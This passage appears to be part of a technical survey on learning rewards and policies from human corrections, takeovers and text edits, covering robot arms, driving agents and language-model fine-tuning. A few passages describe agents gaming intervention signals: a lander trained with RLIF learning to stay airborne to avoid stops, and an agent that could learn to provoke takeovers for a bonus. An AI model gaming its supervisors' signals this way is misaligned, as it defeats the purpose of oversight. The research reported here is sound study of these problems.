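To learn from a correction, the learner has to assume a choice set, meaning the options the labeller could have chosen from. It can treat the corrected path as a demonstration, as the winner of a comparison with the original path, or as a choice among nearby changes, which is how Jeon and colleagues treat physical corrections.

Suppose the robot proposes a path 10 centimetres from the laptop, and the owner moves the path to 20 centimetres. The possible distances are 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 centimetres, and one correction can move the path by at most 10. The robot initially gives three rewards equal probability. The first adds a point for each extra 10 centimetres of clearance, the second subtracts a point for each 10 centimetres of deviation from 20, and the third subtracts a point for each extra 10 centimetres of clearance. With the rationality coefficient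 β at 1, the robot's beliefs after the correction are as follows.

| Reading | Assumed options (cm) | Wider is always better | 20 cm is ideal | Closer is always better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the original | 10, 20 | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| Choice among nearby changes | 0, 10, 20 | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| Demonstration | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 13% | 74% | 13% |

Under the demonstration reading, the robot concludes that the owner probably wants exactly 20 centimetres. That is right if the owner could have chosen any distance and chose the best one. If the owner only made a quick improvement, the robot has mistaken the size of the adjustment for a preference. The other two readings leave open whether a wider path would be better. Of these two, the nearby-changes reading gives stronger evidence against a closer path, because the owner could have moved the path closer and didn't.

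The difference grows over several rounds. If the robot next proposes 20 centimetres and the owner moves the path to 30, the two corrections are consistent as comparisons, since 30 is better than 20 and 20 is better than 10, but they conflict as demonstrations, because the best distance can't be both 20 and 30. The baseline that scored 0.45 and 0.54 in Jain and colleagues' tests had this problem. It stored every correction as if it were the best path, so it gradually accumulated contradictory examples.

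Researchers disagree about how Jain and colleagues' algorithm interprets corrections. Kaufmann and colleagues describe it as treating corrections as demonstrations, although Jain and colleagues stress that the user never has to reveal the best path. Jeon and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two descriptions. They say the algorithm treats the new path as a demonstration but takes only a single step towards fitting it.

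A single step is much the same whether the correction is read as a comparison or as a demonstration. Fitting a comparison with the Bradley–Terry formula also moves the weights along φ(A′) − φ(A), multiplied by the probability the model gave to the wrong answer. In the first example, that probability was 0.5, so the step would be (0.3, −0.1) instead of (0.6, −0.2). Fitting a demonstration moves the weights towards the features of the new path and away from the features expected under the model, which the robot's proposal roughly approximates. The two readings give different results when the learner keeps a correction and fits it repeatedly.

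In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) tested the comparison reading on 876 corrections from 120 people. The participants supervised a seven-jointed robot arm in pick-and-place tasks and could pause and redirect it. The researchers trained models to score states of the arm, then used the scores to infer where on the table the task should end. They measured error as the divergence between the inferred and correct distributions over locations, where 0 is a perfect match.

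| How the learner compared the new path with the planned one | Error with a weighted sum of features | Error with a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison of the paths' average scores | 1.70 | 0.70 |
| Thirty comparisons between matching points on the paths | 1.57 | 0.07 |

Matching the paths point by point probably worked better because comparing averages hides where they differ. The point-by-point version did about as well on people whose corrections it had never seen. The high errors in the middle column suggest that a weighted sum, the form of reward used in coactive learning, was too simple for this problem.

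A baseline that treated each movement in the correction as a choice among movements of equal length inferred goals less accurately than the method that used point-by-point comparisons. The two methods also differed in other ways, so the gap may not come only from how they interpreted the correction. Training also used the correct goals, and no robot acted on the learned scores.

### Turning a push into a reward update

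A push on a moving arm is harder to interpret than a moved waypoint, because the push is a force at one moment and the reward model scores whole paths. The robot has its own planned path, but it must estimate the path the person wanted.

When a person pushes Losey and colleagues' robot, it first spreads the correction along its planned path. It keeps both ends of the path fixed, shifts the waypoint where the person pushed, and changes the steps between neighbouring waypoints as little as possible. If the path has seven waypoints and the push moves the middle one 9 centimetres, the waypoints move by 0, 3, 6, 9, 6, 3 and 0 centimetres. If the robot didn't limit changes to these steps, only the middle waypoint would move, leaving a spike in the path.

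The robot then compares the features of the two paths:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \eta\,[\varphi(\text{bent path}) - \varphi(\text{planned path})]$$

The features are totals over the whole path, and η sets the size of the step. If the push was directly away from the laptop, total clearance rises by 27 centimetres across the seven waypoints, compared with 9 if only one had moved. The robot then plans a new path with the new weights and follows it, repeating the process as long as the person keeps pushing.

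Apart from η, this is the coactive update. Losey and colleagues derived it differently, by assuming that the person wants a path that has a high reward but stays close to the robot's plan, since pushing takes effort. An exact solution would keep track of every possible reward and plan accordingly, which is too slow for a moving arm. The robot instead keeps only its best estimate of the reward and plans as if nobody will push it again. In a small simulation where the exact belief update was feasible, this shortcut raised normalised regret from 0.55 to 0.62.

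The robot could adopt the bent path without learning a reward. In a simulation with a laptop in the way, this took more corrections and more effort from the person, because each push changed only part of the path. The robot that learned a reward avoided the laptop by itself after four corrections.

Ten people then corrected a real seven-jointed arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. They used less force and spent less time pushing when the robot learned from them than when it returned to its original plan after each push (p < 0.0001 for both). On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning robot 5.1 for understanding what they wanted and the non-learning robot 1.7. They didn't find the learning robot significantly more predictable. The researchers had chosen the goal and shown it to participants beforehand, and only one weight was wrong in each task, so the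 study didn't test whether people can teach several preferences of their own.

### Unintended effects of a push

A person who pushes a cup down towards the table may also tilt it. Suppose the push raises the feature for closeness to the table by 0.5 and the tilt feature by 0.2. The update changes both weights, so the robot learns to tilt the cup as well as lower it, and the person has to correct the tilt later.

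Losey and colleagues also tested a rule that updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. In this example, it would change the weight for closeness but not the one for tilt. They simulated a person who wanted the cup lower but tended to pull it towards their own body. The robot that updated every weight needed corrections in an average of 5.2 time steps, compared with 3.6 for the robot that updated a single weight. When the simulated person made no mistakes, the two rules worked equally well.

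Twelve people tried both rules on the real arm after the researchers explained how each one worked. When the weights for height and tilt were both wrong, updating one weight at a time produced a more accurate final reward. When only the height weight was wrong, this rule protected the correct tilt weight but learned the height weight less accurately. In both tasks, it made fewer updates in the wrong direction. Participants also reported less need to undo earlier corrections, though they didn't push significantly less hard or for significantly less time.

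The rule works only if the intended change is the largest. If someone tries to lower a cup slightly but accidentally tilts it a lot, the robot will learn only from the tilt. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) interprets connected pushes together instead of treating each as separate evidence. This could help when a second push is meant to fix a side effect of the first.

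A person can also push the robot to correct a feature that it doesn't measure. The update then credits whichever measured features happened to change. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) compared a coactive learner with the paper's own method, which doesn't rely on a fixed list of features. A simulated person gave each learner one demonstration and 19 corrections on a real robot. The paper's method did better when one or more relevant features were missing.

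### Changing the scene instead of the path

Correcting a robot's motion doesn't always show which object a person cares about. If a cup stands next to a laptop and the owner drags the robot's arm 20 centimetres away from both, the correction could be about either object. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) proposes keeping the robot's motion fixed while the person edits the scene. The owner could replay the same path and move only the laptop.

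| Change | Distance from laptop | Distance from cup | Robot's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner moves the arm | Increases | Increases | Changes |
| Owner moves the laptop | Increases | Stays the same | Stays the same |

The second change can't be feedback on the arm's posture, its speed or the cup. In Ngui and colleagues' set-up, the person works in extended reality with a virtual robot and virtual objects, so nothing breaks if the robot passes over the laptop. The person can also change an object's properties, for example by replacing a full cup with an empty one.

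Ngui and colleagues' method learns from feature traces, as Bobu and colleagues' did, but a trace can now show an object moving instead of the arm. The study compared the earlier feature-learning method with three new models. One, the relational model, scores each object separately, using its type, its properties and its position relative to the robot's hand. The other two are graph models, which also represent relations between objects.

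When the cup was beside the laptop, every model trained on arm movements treated the area around both objects as bad, although only the laptop mattered. When the traces instead showed the laptop moving away, the relational model learned roughly the right feature. The graph models marked too wide an area, and the earlier method, which had less information about the scene, couldn't link the feature to the laptop. Editing the scene therefore removed the ambiguity only for a model with suitable inputs.

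The graph models did better than the earlier method when the robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. Their error was close to zero for a closed cup, when the laptop didn't matter, whereas the earlier method learned the same feature for both cups. That test used arm movements with each cup instead of scene edits, so it shows that recording objects' properties helps, but not whether the edits do.

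The researchers made all the traces themselves, knowing which feature each one was meant to teach, and they haven't yet tested how other people would choose between moving the robot and moving the scene. The method also learns which features to measure, but not how much each one matters. Ngui and colleagues suggest asking people to stop editing as soon as the robot's motion becomes acceptable, which could show how large a detour the robot should take to avoid the laptop.

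## How does a reward model learn from people who take over while the agent acts?

A person supervising an agent that is already moving has to decide immediately whether to let it continue, whereas someone editing a finished path or a virtual scene has time to compare the two versions. In the usual procedure, the agent acts under its own policy while the person watches. If something is going wrong, the person takes control, steers the agent out of trouble and hands control back. The learning program then updates the agent from the recording, the agent tries again, and the cycle repeats.

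Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup towards a laptop. The owner grabs the joystick, steers the arm round the laptop and lets go. The steering shows a path the owner found acceptable. The timing of the takeover suggests that something in the moments just before it was bad enough to act on. The owner left the arm alone earlier and afterwards, which suggests that it was doing well enough then.

The recording doesn't show what the arm would have done without the takeover. It might have carried the cup over the keyboard, or turned away five centimetres later. If the robot had planned its whole path, the learner can compare the takeover with the rest of the plan. Many policies choose only one action at a time, so the learner has to predict the missing part or do without it. An attentive owner makes this harder by never letting the arm reach the laptop, so the learner gets no recording of the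 outcome that is most important to avoid.

### Copying what the person did

DAgger, an imitation method from 2011, lets the agent act and asks an expert for the right action in each situation the agent reaches. This covers situations caused by the agent's own errors, which ordinary demonstrations tend to miss. But people steer badly when their inputs have no effect, or take effect only some of the time. *HG-DAgger* ("human-gated" DAgger; Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) therefore gave the person full control from when they took over until they chose to hand it back.

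The HG-DAgger experiments used a two-lane road with stationary cars about every 30 metres. In a real vehicle with simulated obstacles, the driver took control by turning the steering wheel and returned it by pressing a button. Every policy started from 10,000 recorded expert actions, and each training method then added 2,000 more per round for up to five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or behavioural cloning, measured by how often the car left the road or hit something.

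HG-DAgger trains the policy only on actions taken under human control, so it discards the agent's mistakes. It also uses the timing of takeovers to estimate how much uncertainty in the policy signals danger. It trains several policies, measures how much they disagree at each takeover, and sets the danger threshold at the average of the last quarter of these measurements.

### Penalising what came before

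Copying the person who takes over works badly if they step in late. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake at the last moment rather than to avoid such situations.

RLIF instead gives the agent's last action before a takeover a reward of −1 and every other action 0. It then trains the policy by reinforcement learning, which takes future rewards into account, so earlier actions that led towards the takeover lose value too. The person doesn't have to steer well, but RLIF relies on them being more likely to step in when the agent acts badly. Luo and colleagues report that RLIF performed two to three times as well on average as the best variants of DAgger. One of their simulated supervisors had about a 95% chance of stepping in whenever its own action was better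 than the agent's by a set margin.

Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, spread the penalty over several steps, since the cause of a takeover may lie further back. If t is the last step before the takeover and i counts backwards from it, the adjusted reward is

$$\tilde{r}_{t-i} = r_{t-i} - \lambda \rho^{\,i}$$

λ is the size of the penalty and ρ is its rate of decay. The table shows a simple example next to the values in the experiments.

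| Step | Penalty with λ = 1, ρ = 0.5 | Penalty with λ = 0.05, ρ = 0.6 (experiments) |
|---|---|---|
| Last before the takeover | 1 | 0.05 |
| One earlier | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Two earlier | 0.25 | 0.018 |

In the experiments, the agent gained 10 points for succeeding and lost 2 for failing. Only the first two takeovers in an episode led to penalties, which totalled at most 0.2 points and so couldn't outweigh the points for the task.

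Res-HIL also learns from the person's actions. It starts with a fixed policy trained on 20 demonstrations and learns a correction to add to that policy's actions. During a takeover, the difference between the person's action and the fixed policy's action becomes a target for the correction to copy. On an easy peg-insertion task, the full method reached 100% success in 8 minutes. Without the timing penalty, it reached 92% after 30 minutes, and people still had to keep stepping in. Without copying, it reached only 20%. The person's actions therefore seem to have contributed more than the timing of the takeovers. However, the copying also covered the original demonstrations, and Iavorskaia and colleagues ran this comparison on only one task.

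### Preferences over states the agent never reached

The program in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) predicts once a second where the agent would go over the next ten steps if it repeated its current action, and draws the path on the screen. If the path leads to a crash, the person takes over. The program then treats the person's action as better than the agent's in the current state and in each of the next L predicted states.

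Suppose a car is heading for a barrier and the driver steers left. With L = 4, this takeover produces a comparison at each of four predicted points, with "left" preferred to "straight on" each time. The car never reached those points, so copying the driver would have taught it nothing about them. A larger L covers more of the dangerous states but makes the labels less reliable, because a driver who was actually that close to the barrier might have braked instead. In the driving tests, L = 4 worked best.

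A person then supervised 10,000 steps of simulated driving, which took 12 minutes. The resulting policy succeeded in 76% of test episodes, compared with 46% for the next best method. The person controlled the car for 29% of the steps, compared with 49%. Cai and colleagues assume that the person always knows the best action, and they haven't tried the method on a physical robot.

*OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) also treats the person's action as better than the one the agent proposed, but only in the state where the person overrode it. It gives this comparison less weight once the agent's current action appears as good as the person's.

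None of these methods learns a reward model. HG-DAgger and Predictive Preference Learning adjust the policy directly, and OHP-RL adds its comparisons to ordinary training on a task reward. RLIF and Res-HIL turn takeovers into rewards, but they use a penalty rule that researchers wrote in advance. These methods can produce a good policy for one agent without producing a score that could be used to train another agent.

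### Learning scores from the moments before a takeover

Wang and Fitzgerald's study of 876 corrections does learn such a score. It uses what the person did by comparing the robot's planned path with the corrected one. It also builds comparisons from the robot's behaviour before the person stepped in, using only the timing of the takeover.

One version assumes that the robot's behaviour got steadily worse until the person objected, so each moment counts as better than the next. Five moments give four comparisons between neighbours, or ten if the learner compares every pair. Another version allows for a good start by assuming that the behaviour improved to a peak and then declined. Nobody recorded when the peak occurred, so the learner alternates between estimating its timing and refitting the scores.

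In the goal-inference test, the learner estimates where on the table the person wanted the robot to finish. It calculates how well the comparisons fit each of about 2,500 locations. If the arm was moving away from a location before the takeover, its behaviour was getting worse relative to that goal, so the location becomes more probable. In the forecasting test, a neural network receives up to ten seconds of scores and predicts how long it will be until the person steps in.

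| Source of the comparisons | Error in inferring the goal | Error in forecasting the takeover (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Planned and corrected paths, average scores | 0.70 | 1.12 |
| Planned and corrected paths, point by point | 0.07 | 1.18 |
| Before the takeover, steadily worse, neighbours | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| Before the takeover, steadily worse, all pairs | 0.22 | 1.14 |
| Before the takeover, better then worse, neighbours | 0.24 | 1.11 |
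| Before the takeover, better then worse, all pairs | 0.50 | 1.20 |

All the scores in the table come from neural networks, and the forecasting errors are for the best of three ways of weighting the training data. People's corrections were more useful than the timing of their takeovers for predicting where they wanted the arm to go, but less useful for predicting when they would take over. Even so, the moments before a takeover were enough to identify the goal quite well, without any information about the corrected path.

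The assumption of steady decline did better than the more flexible one in both tests, although it must be wrong for some robots that started well. The flexible assumption probably did worse because a badly estimated peak reverses many of the comparisons around it.

Wang and Fitzgerald also trained one scoring function on the steadily-worse comparisons between neighbours and another on the point-by-point comparisons, and used them together. In each test, the pair did about as well as the better of the two alone, and it continued to perform well on people whose corrections were not in the training data. Shuffling the order of the scores made the pair's forecasts significantly worse, so the forecasts depended on how the scores changed over time and not only on their level.

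The forecasting test is easier than the task a working robot would face. Every recording in it ended in a takeover, so the network only had to predict when the person would step in, not whether they would. The network also received scores calculated for the correct goal.

### Takeovers as material for later judgement

In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) trained agents with a reward model that drew partly on takeovers, but the decision to take over was not the label. One person gave the agent instructions in a simulated house, such as to put a roll of tissue in the bath. In some sessions a second person, the co-pilot, watched from the agent's viewpoint. If the agent clearly failed, the co-pilot took over, completed the task and returned control.

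Other people later watched recordings and marked when the agent or co-pilot made progress or a mistake. A later moment is preferred to an earlier one if all the marks between them are positive, and the earlier moment is preferred if they are all negative. The reward model fits these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula, and the agent's reward at each step is the rise in the model's score.

Whole sessions were too different for people to compare easily, a problem avoided by comparing moments within one session. Sessions with a co-pilot were useful because they showed a mistake and its repair in the same room, under the same instruction. The co-pilot helped produce the behaviour, and passive observers judged it.

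The raters made 5.1 million marks on about 365,000 recordings, which also included sessions between two people and sessions in which the agent worked without a co-pilot. In live tests, the trained agent succeeded 89% of the time, or 93% of people's success rate in the same role. The result covers all the recordings together, so it doesn't show how much the takeovers added.

### Emergency stops

An emergency stop shows when a person intervened, but not what the agent should have done instead. In an example from *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026), a supervisor stops a simulated lander whenever it descends too fast near the ground. The lander can avoid stops by landing gently or by never approaching the ground. When trained with RLIF, a method that learns only to avoid interventions, it learned to stay in the air.

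One measure of how informative a supervisor's stops are is the gap in true reward between the best and worst policies that minimise stops. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the ideal one, only the ideal policy minimises stops, so the gap is zero. If the supervisor stops only one bad action in one state, many policies minimise stops, and some of them are useless.

Their method, RIFT, chooses among the remaining policies by staying close to the one the agent started with. Suppose that near the ground the original policy descends fast 60% of the time, descends slowly 30% of the time and hovers 10% of the time. People's stops rule out the fast descent. RLIF's objective scores the other two equally, so in a one-step version of the problem RLIF would choose each half the time. RIFT would keep their original three-to-one ratio and descend slowly 75% of the time. This helps only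 if the original policy already tended towards landing.

A reward model can also learn from a person stopping the agent. The stop can be treated as a choice of standing still over carrying on, but the learner has to estimate what would have happened if the agent had carried on.

### When people step in

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks, and rated its actions with a well-trained reference policy. The robot's action at the moment of a takeover was hardly worse than the actions people let pass. People tended instead to step in after the robot had stopped making progress or had lost ground.

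This conflicts with how some simulated supervisors in the RLIF tests behaved, which was to react to a single bad action. Teegavarapu and colleagues built a simulated supervisor that reacts to stalled progress, and tests with it ranked six learning methods in the same order as tests with real people. Six methods are few for such a check, and one was the researchers' own. When four people supervised two simulated tasks, RLIF failed to learn within the time allowed.

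That method adds a small bonus for steps under human control. Ordinary reinforcement learning could credit this bonus to the mistakes that made the person take over, so the agent would learn to provoke takeovers. The method prevents this by calculating future rewards without the bonus.

Late reactions cause a similar problem for penalties. Res-HIL's robot takes seven steps a second, so its three penalised steps cover less than half a second. If the person needs a second to notice a mistake and move the controller, the mistake falls outside the penalised steps. Kelly and colleagues warn that HG-DAgger is unsuitable wherever people can't recognise and react to danger quickly.

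People also differ in how much they tolerate. One owner may take over when the cup is 20 centimetres from the laptop and another at 5, though both care equally about the laptop. A learner that ignores this will conclude that the first owner cares more. Korkmaz and Bıyık, in *MILE*, model how takeovers occur, and Wang and Fitzgerald's adaptation of their method includes a threshold, c:

$$P(\text{takeover}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\text{gap} - c}{\sigma}\right)$$

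The gap is how far the robot's expected behaviour falls short of what the person wants, σ is the noise in the person's decision, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. With a gap of 1 and σ = 1, a person with a threshold of 0.5 has a 69% chance of taking over, and a person with a threshold of 2 has a 16% chance.

### Does silence mean approval?

RLIF gives the highest available reward to every step without a takeover, so it treats the lack of a takeover as full approval. Under the threshold model, no takeover means only that the behaviour probably wasn't bad enough for the person to step in. Korkmaz and Bıyık argue that the steps without takeovers contain feedback that most methods ignore, and that modelling takeovers makes it possible to learn a policy from only a few of them.

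How much a robot can learn from a person not intervening depends on the person. Suppose the robot thinks its owner is equally likely to mind its path (a gap of 1) or not (a gap of 0), and the owner does nothing.

| Owner | Probability that they mind, after silence |
|---|---|
| Steps in readily (c = 0.5) | 31% |
| Tolerates a lot (c = 2) | 46% |
| Isn't watching | 50% |

The reward model learns almost nothing when the tolerant owner doesn't take over, and the recording may not show whether an owner was being tolerant or had looked away. People are likely to look away because, as Cai and colleagues point out, methods of this kind require them to watch all of training, anticipate what the agent will do and react at once. Drawing the predicted path on the screen is meant to reduce how much they have to anticipate.

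The robot can also ask a person to take over. ThriftyDAgger, described in the survey *Physical AI* (2026), does this when the situation is unfamiliar or the robot seems unlikely to complete the task. The person can do something else between requests, but the lack of an intervention no longer gives any information about the robot's behaviour. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) identifies the timing of these handovers as a key influence on data quality and on how much the policy improves.

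### Moving the decision to a learned agent

*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives most of the supervision to a second learning program, called a scheduler. At each decision point, the scheduler can leave the robot's policy in control, steer the arm back towards the path of a successful demonstration, or run a programmed plan for the task. It learns which option works best from the task reward, with a small penalty for each use of assistance. It must sometimes leave the policy unassisted to test whether the policy has improved. A person can still override everything for safety.

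The researchers compared it with three earlier systems on five tasks with a real robot arm, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel.

| Who handles routine takeovers | Success after training | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 84% | 54% |
| A program that follows one demonstration | 74% | 14% |
| A recovery program trained in advance | 84% | 19% |
| UniIntervene++ | 90% | 0.8% |

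With UniIntervene++, the robot received help during 56% of the training steps, but nearly all of that help was automated. On a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as it improved.

Automating takeovers saves much human effort but removes most of the human signal. According to Lin and colleagues, the remaining human takeovers were mainly safety overrides early in training, and on the towel task the share of steps under human control rounded to 0.00%. The timing of an automated takeover reflects the task reward and the penalties the researchers set, so a reward model trained on it would recover those, not the wishes of anyone watching. The method suits tasks for which someone can already define success. If the reward only records whether the cup arrives, an arm that carries it over the laptop succeeds, and nothing in the reward would trigger a takeover.

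## How do the three forms work when the behaviour is text?

A chatbot usually finishes its response before anyone has read it, so people rarely take over halfway. Co-generative feedback on text therefore consists mostly of edits to a finished draft.

Suppose someone asks a language model to tell colleagues that the budget meeting has moved to Thursday, and the model writes two messages. One opens with "I hope this message finds you well" and gives the right day. The other is brief but says Tuesday. A labeller can pick one, write a new message or edit a draft.

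| What the labeller does | What the training data contain | What the data can train |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the message with the right day | Both messages and the choice | The reward model, or the policy directly |
| Writes a new message | The labeller's message | The policy, by imitation |
| Deletes the greeting from the chosen message | The draft and the edited version | The reward model, the policy or both |

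A language model's policy gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Supervised fine-tuning, the text version of behavioural cloning, raises the probability of the tokens the labeller wrote. If the labeller wrote "Thursday" and the model gave it a probability of 0.2, the penalty is 1.61. At a probability of 0.8, the penalty is 0.22. The penalty doesn't measure how much worse a different message would have been.

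### Writing first, ranking second

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, by having labellers both write and judge text. The labellers were about 40 contractors, chosen partly by a screening test.

| Data | Training prompts | What they trained |
|---|---|---|
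| Responses written by labellers | About 13,000 | The policy, by supervised fine-tuning |
| Labellers' rankings of model responses | 33,000 | The reward model |
| Prompts without labels | 31,000 | The policy, by reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores |

A labeller ranked four to nine responses at a time, which gave 6 to 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, because each response could appear in up to eight pairs. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from each prompt together in training.

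The labellers' written responses affected the reward model only indirectly. The reward model began as a copy of the fine-tuned policy without its last layer, and the researchers shifted its scores so that the written responses scored zero on average. Most of the responses that labellers ranked also came from policies trained on written responses. During reinforcement learning, a penalty kept the new policy close to the fine-tuned one.

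In tests, labellers preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of a model trained only on written responses 73% of the time. Training on labellers' rankings therefore added a lot to what the model had learned from written responses. But a ranking isn't necessarily worth more than a written response, since the rankings covered two and a half times as many prompts and were used to train a model that could already follow instructions.

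### Editing the preferred response

Two years later, Meta added editing. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators compared two responses from different models and rated how strongly they preferred one. They could then improve the preferred response by changing the text themselves or telling the model what to change. For some prompts this produced three ranked responses, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last.

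In the meeting example, the two drafts differ in day, length and greeting, so the labeller's choice doesn't show which of these mattered. The edited version differs from the chosen draft only in its greeting, so comparing those two gives evidence about the greeting alone. As with robot paths, editing also helps when all the options are poor.

The reward model trained on preference data from every round of collection. The policy trained on the latest batches through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the Bradley–Terry model without a separate reward model. DPO treats the change in a response's probability since the start of training as its reward:

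$$\text{implied reward}(y) = k \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here π is the policy in training, π_ref is the policy before training and k is a constant, which Meta set to 0.1. If training has doubled the probability of the preferred message and halved that of the other, their implied rewards differ by 0.1 × ln 4, or 0.14. The predicted probability of the labeller's choice is then only 0.53, so training continues to raise the preferred message's probability relative to the other's.

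Labellers' judgements also reached the policy through the examples it imitated. For each prompt, a recent version of Llama 3 wrote 10 to 30 responses, and the reward model picked the best one for the policy to imitate. Models wrote most of the text used in fine-tuning, and human annotations made up 2.4% of the non-English data. Compared with InstructGPT, people had largely moved from writing examples to judging and editing what models wrote.

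### Editing in 2025

In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA recruited more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries and asked three to five of them to write comments on each response. Different annotators then edited the response using the three most consistent comments. The resulting data contained 14,461 edited responses.

The edits were mainly used to train a policy that revises drafts. Another model learned to write the comments. For 3,274 responses, the data also included an edit that followed the comments and one that ignored them, and a model learned from these pairs to recognise good edits. People's corrections thus supplied both examples to imitate and preferences to learn from.

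Edits can also train a reward model directly. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used 1,282 paragraphs that language models had drafted and professional writers had edited. They treated each edited paragraph as better than its draft, and some of their reward models also learned from quality scores from 1 to 10.

Their best model picked the better text in 74% of pairs on a benchmark of 4,729 judgements, while general-purpose language models did little better than chance. A reward model trained this way might only learn to recognise signs of human editing. The benchmark partly guards against this by including pairs written entirely by models and pairs written entirely by people. In a separate test, nine experienced writers agreed with the reward model's preferences 66% of the time, and 72% of the time when its scores for the two texts differed by more than a point.

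### Three readings of a user's edit

Unlike paid annotators, who edit because someone asks them to, users of writing assistants edit because they need the result. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) studies how to learn from these everyday edits.

In this protocol, the learner first trains on a log of prompts, drafts and edited versions, then writes drafts for a series of new prompts. The user edits each draft, and the learner receives a penalty equal to the edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the draft into the final version. The aim is to keep the total penalty low.

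| Reading of the edit | What the learner does |
|---|---|
| Supervision | Fine-tunes the policy to imitate the edited version |
| Preference | Treats the edited version as better than the draft and applies DPO |
| Cost | Learns to predict the edit distance, then trains a policy to keep it low |

Only the cost reading produces a separate reward model, since a predicted cost is a reward with its sign reversed.

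Misra and colleagues compare the readings mathematically, using two assumptions about users. If q(y′ | x, y) is the probability that a user with prompt x changes draft y into y′, and π* is the ideal policy, they assume that

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

For example, if the ideal policy would write message B four times as often as message A, users are four times as likely to change A into B as B into A. This makes the edits consistent with the Bradley–Terry model. The other assumption is that the user has a probability of at least γ of turning any draft into the best response.

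Under these assumptions, editing reduces the distance between the responses and the ideal policy by at least a fraction γ. Suppose the drafts are 0.5 away, on a scale where 0 means identical probabilities and 1 means no overlap. If γ is 0.9, the edited versions are at most 0.05 away, but if γ is 0.2, they may still be 0.4 away. A policy trained to imitate the edits can retain this remaining error, however many edits it is trained on.

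The guarantee for the preference reading doesn't depend on γ, because a partly improved response is still better than the draft. It does require the logged drafts and edits to cover the kinds of response that the candidate policies might produce. The cost reading requires the original policy to have produced good responses often enough, and works best when the cost is a simple function of the text. For all three readings, the bounds imply that halving the error takes about four times as many edits.

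### Tests with simulated users

Misra and colleagues tested the supervision and preference readings on summaries and emails. A language model played the user. Its hidden preferences, such as bullet points in a summary or a professional greeting in an email, depended on the source of the text. A thorough user edited for every preference, while a partial user edited for a random selection of them. The logs contained 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails for each type of user.

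They also tried two combinations. In one, they trained a single policy on both readings at once. In the other, they trained several policies separately, then chose which policy should answer next based on how much the user edited new responses. The table gives the average edit distance over 200 new prompts, divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better. The user in these final tests was always thorough.

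| Method | Summaries, thorough user's log | Summaries, partial user's log | Emails, thorough user's log | Emails, partial user's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on edits | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervision | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both readings in one policy | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between policies | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

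As the theory predicted, imitation did worse when the logged edits were partial, and on summaries it hardly improved on the untrained model. With partial edits, learning from preferences did better than imitation on both tasks, though on summaries the gap was small compared with the variation between runs. Neither method was consistently better when the edits were thorough.

In one case, preference learning also made summaries worse than no training did. Policies trained with DPO tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, which may have contributed to this result even though the researchers trimmed the repetition.

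Switching between policies was never the best method, but it avoided large failures. In the table's averages, it was at most 0.08 behind each log's best method, while the single combined policy was up to 0.15 behind. The two were nearly tied on the paper's measure of the worst gap, at 0.159 and 0.161. The pattern was similar when a different language model simulated the user in the final tests.

Misra and colleagues didn't test the cost reading because it was hard to implement, so their experiments don't show how well a reward model learned from edit distance would work. The simulated partial user may also have been more helpful than a real one, because it chose at random which preferences to act on, so each one appeared somewhere in the log. A person who always skips laborious changes would leave no evidence of the preferences behind them, and neither imitation nor preference learning could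 recover those preferences.

### What an edit hides

Some of NVIDIA's data suggest that people favour quick changes. Among the 3,274 responses with two edits, the edits that ignored the comments shortened the text by an average of 122 characters, while those that followed the comments lengthened it by 33. Wang and colleagues say this is because deleting text is easier than writing it. A reward model trained on the careless edits might learn that people like short responses, when the editors only wanted to finish sooner.

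Lengths varied widely, and edited responses to coding prompts were 782 characters longer on average, probably because editors added code comments, explanations and code for unusual cases. Wang and colleagues also had each editor summarise the changes, which helped them identify which comments the editor had acted on. Ordinary users' edits don't come with such a summary.

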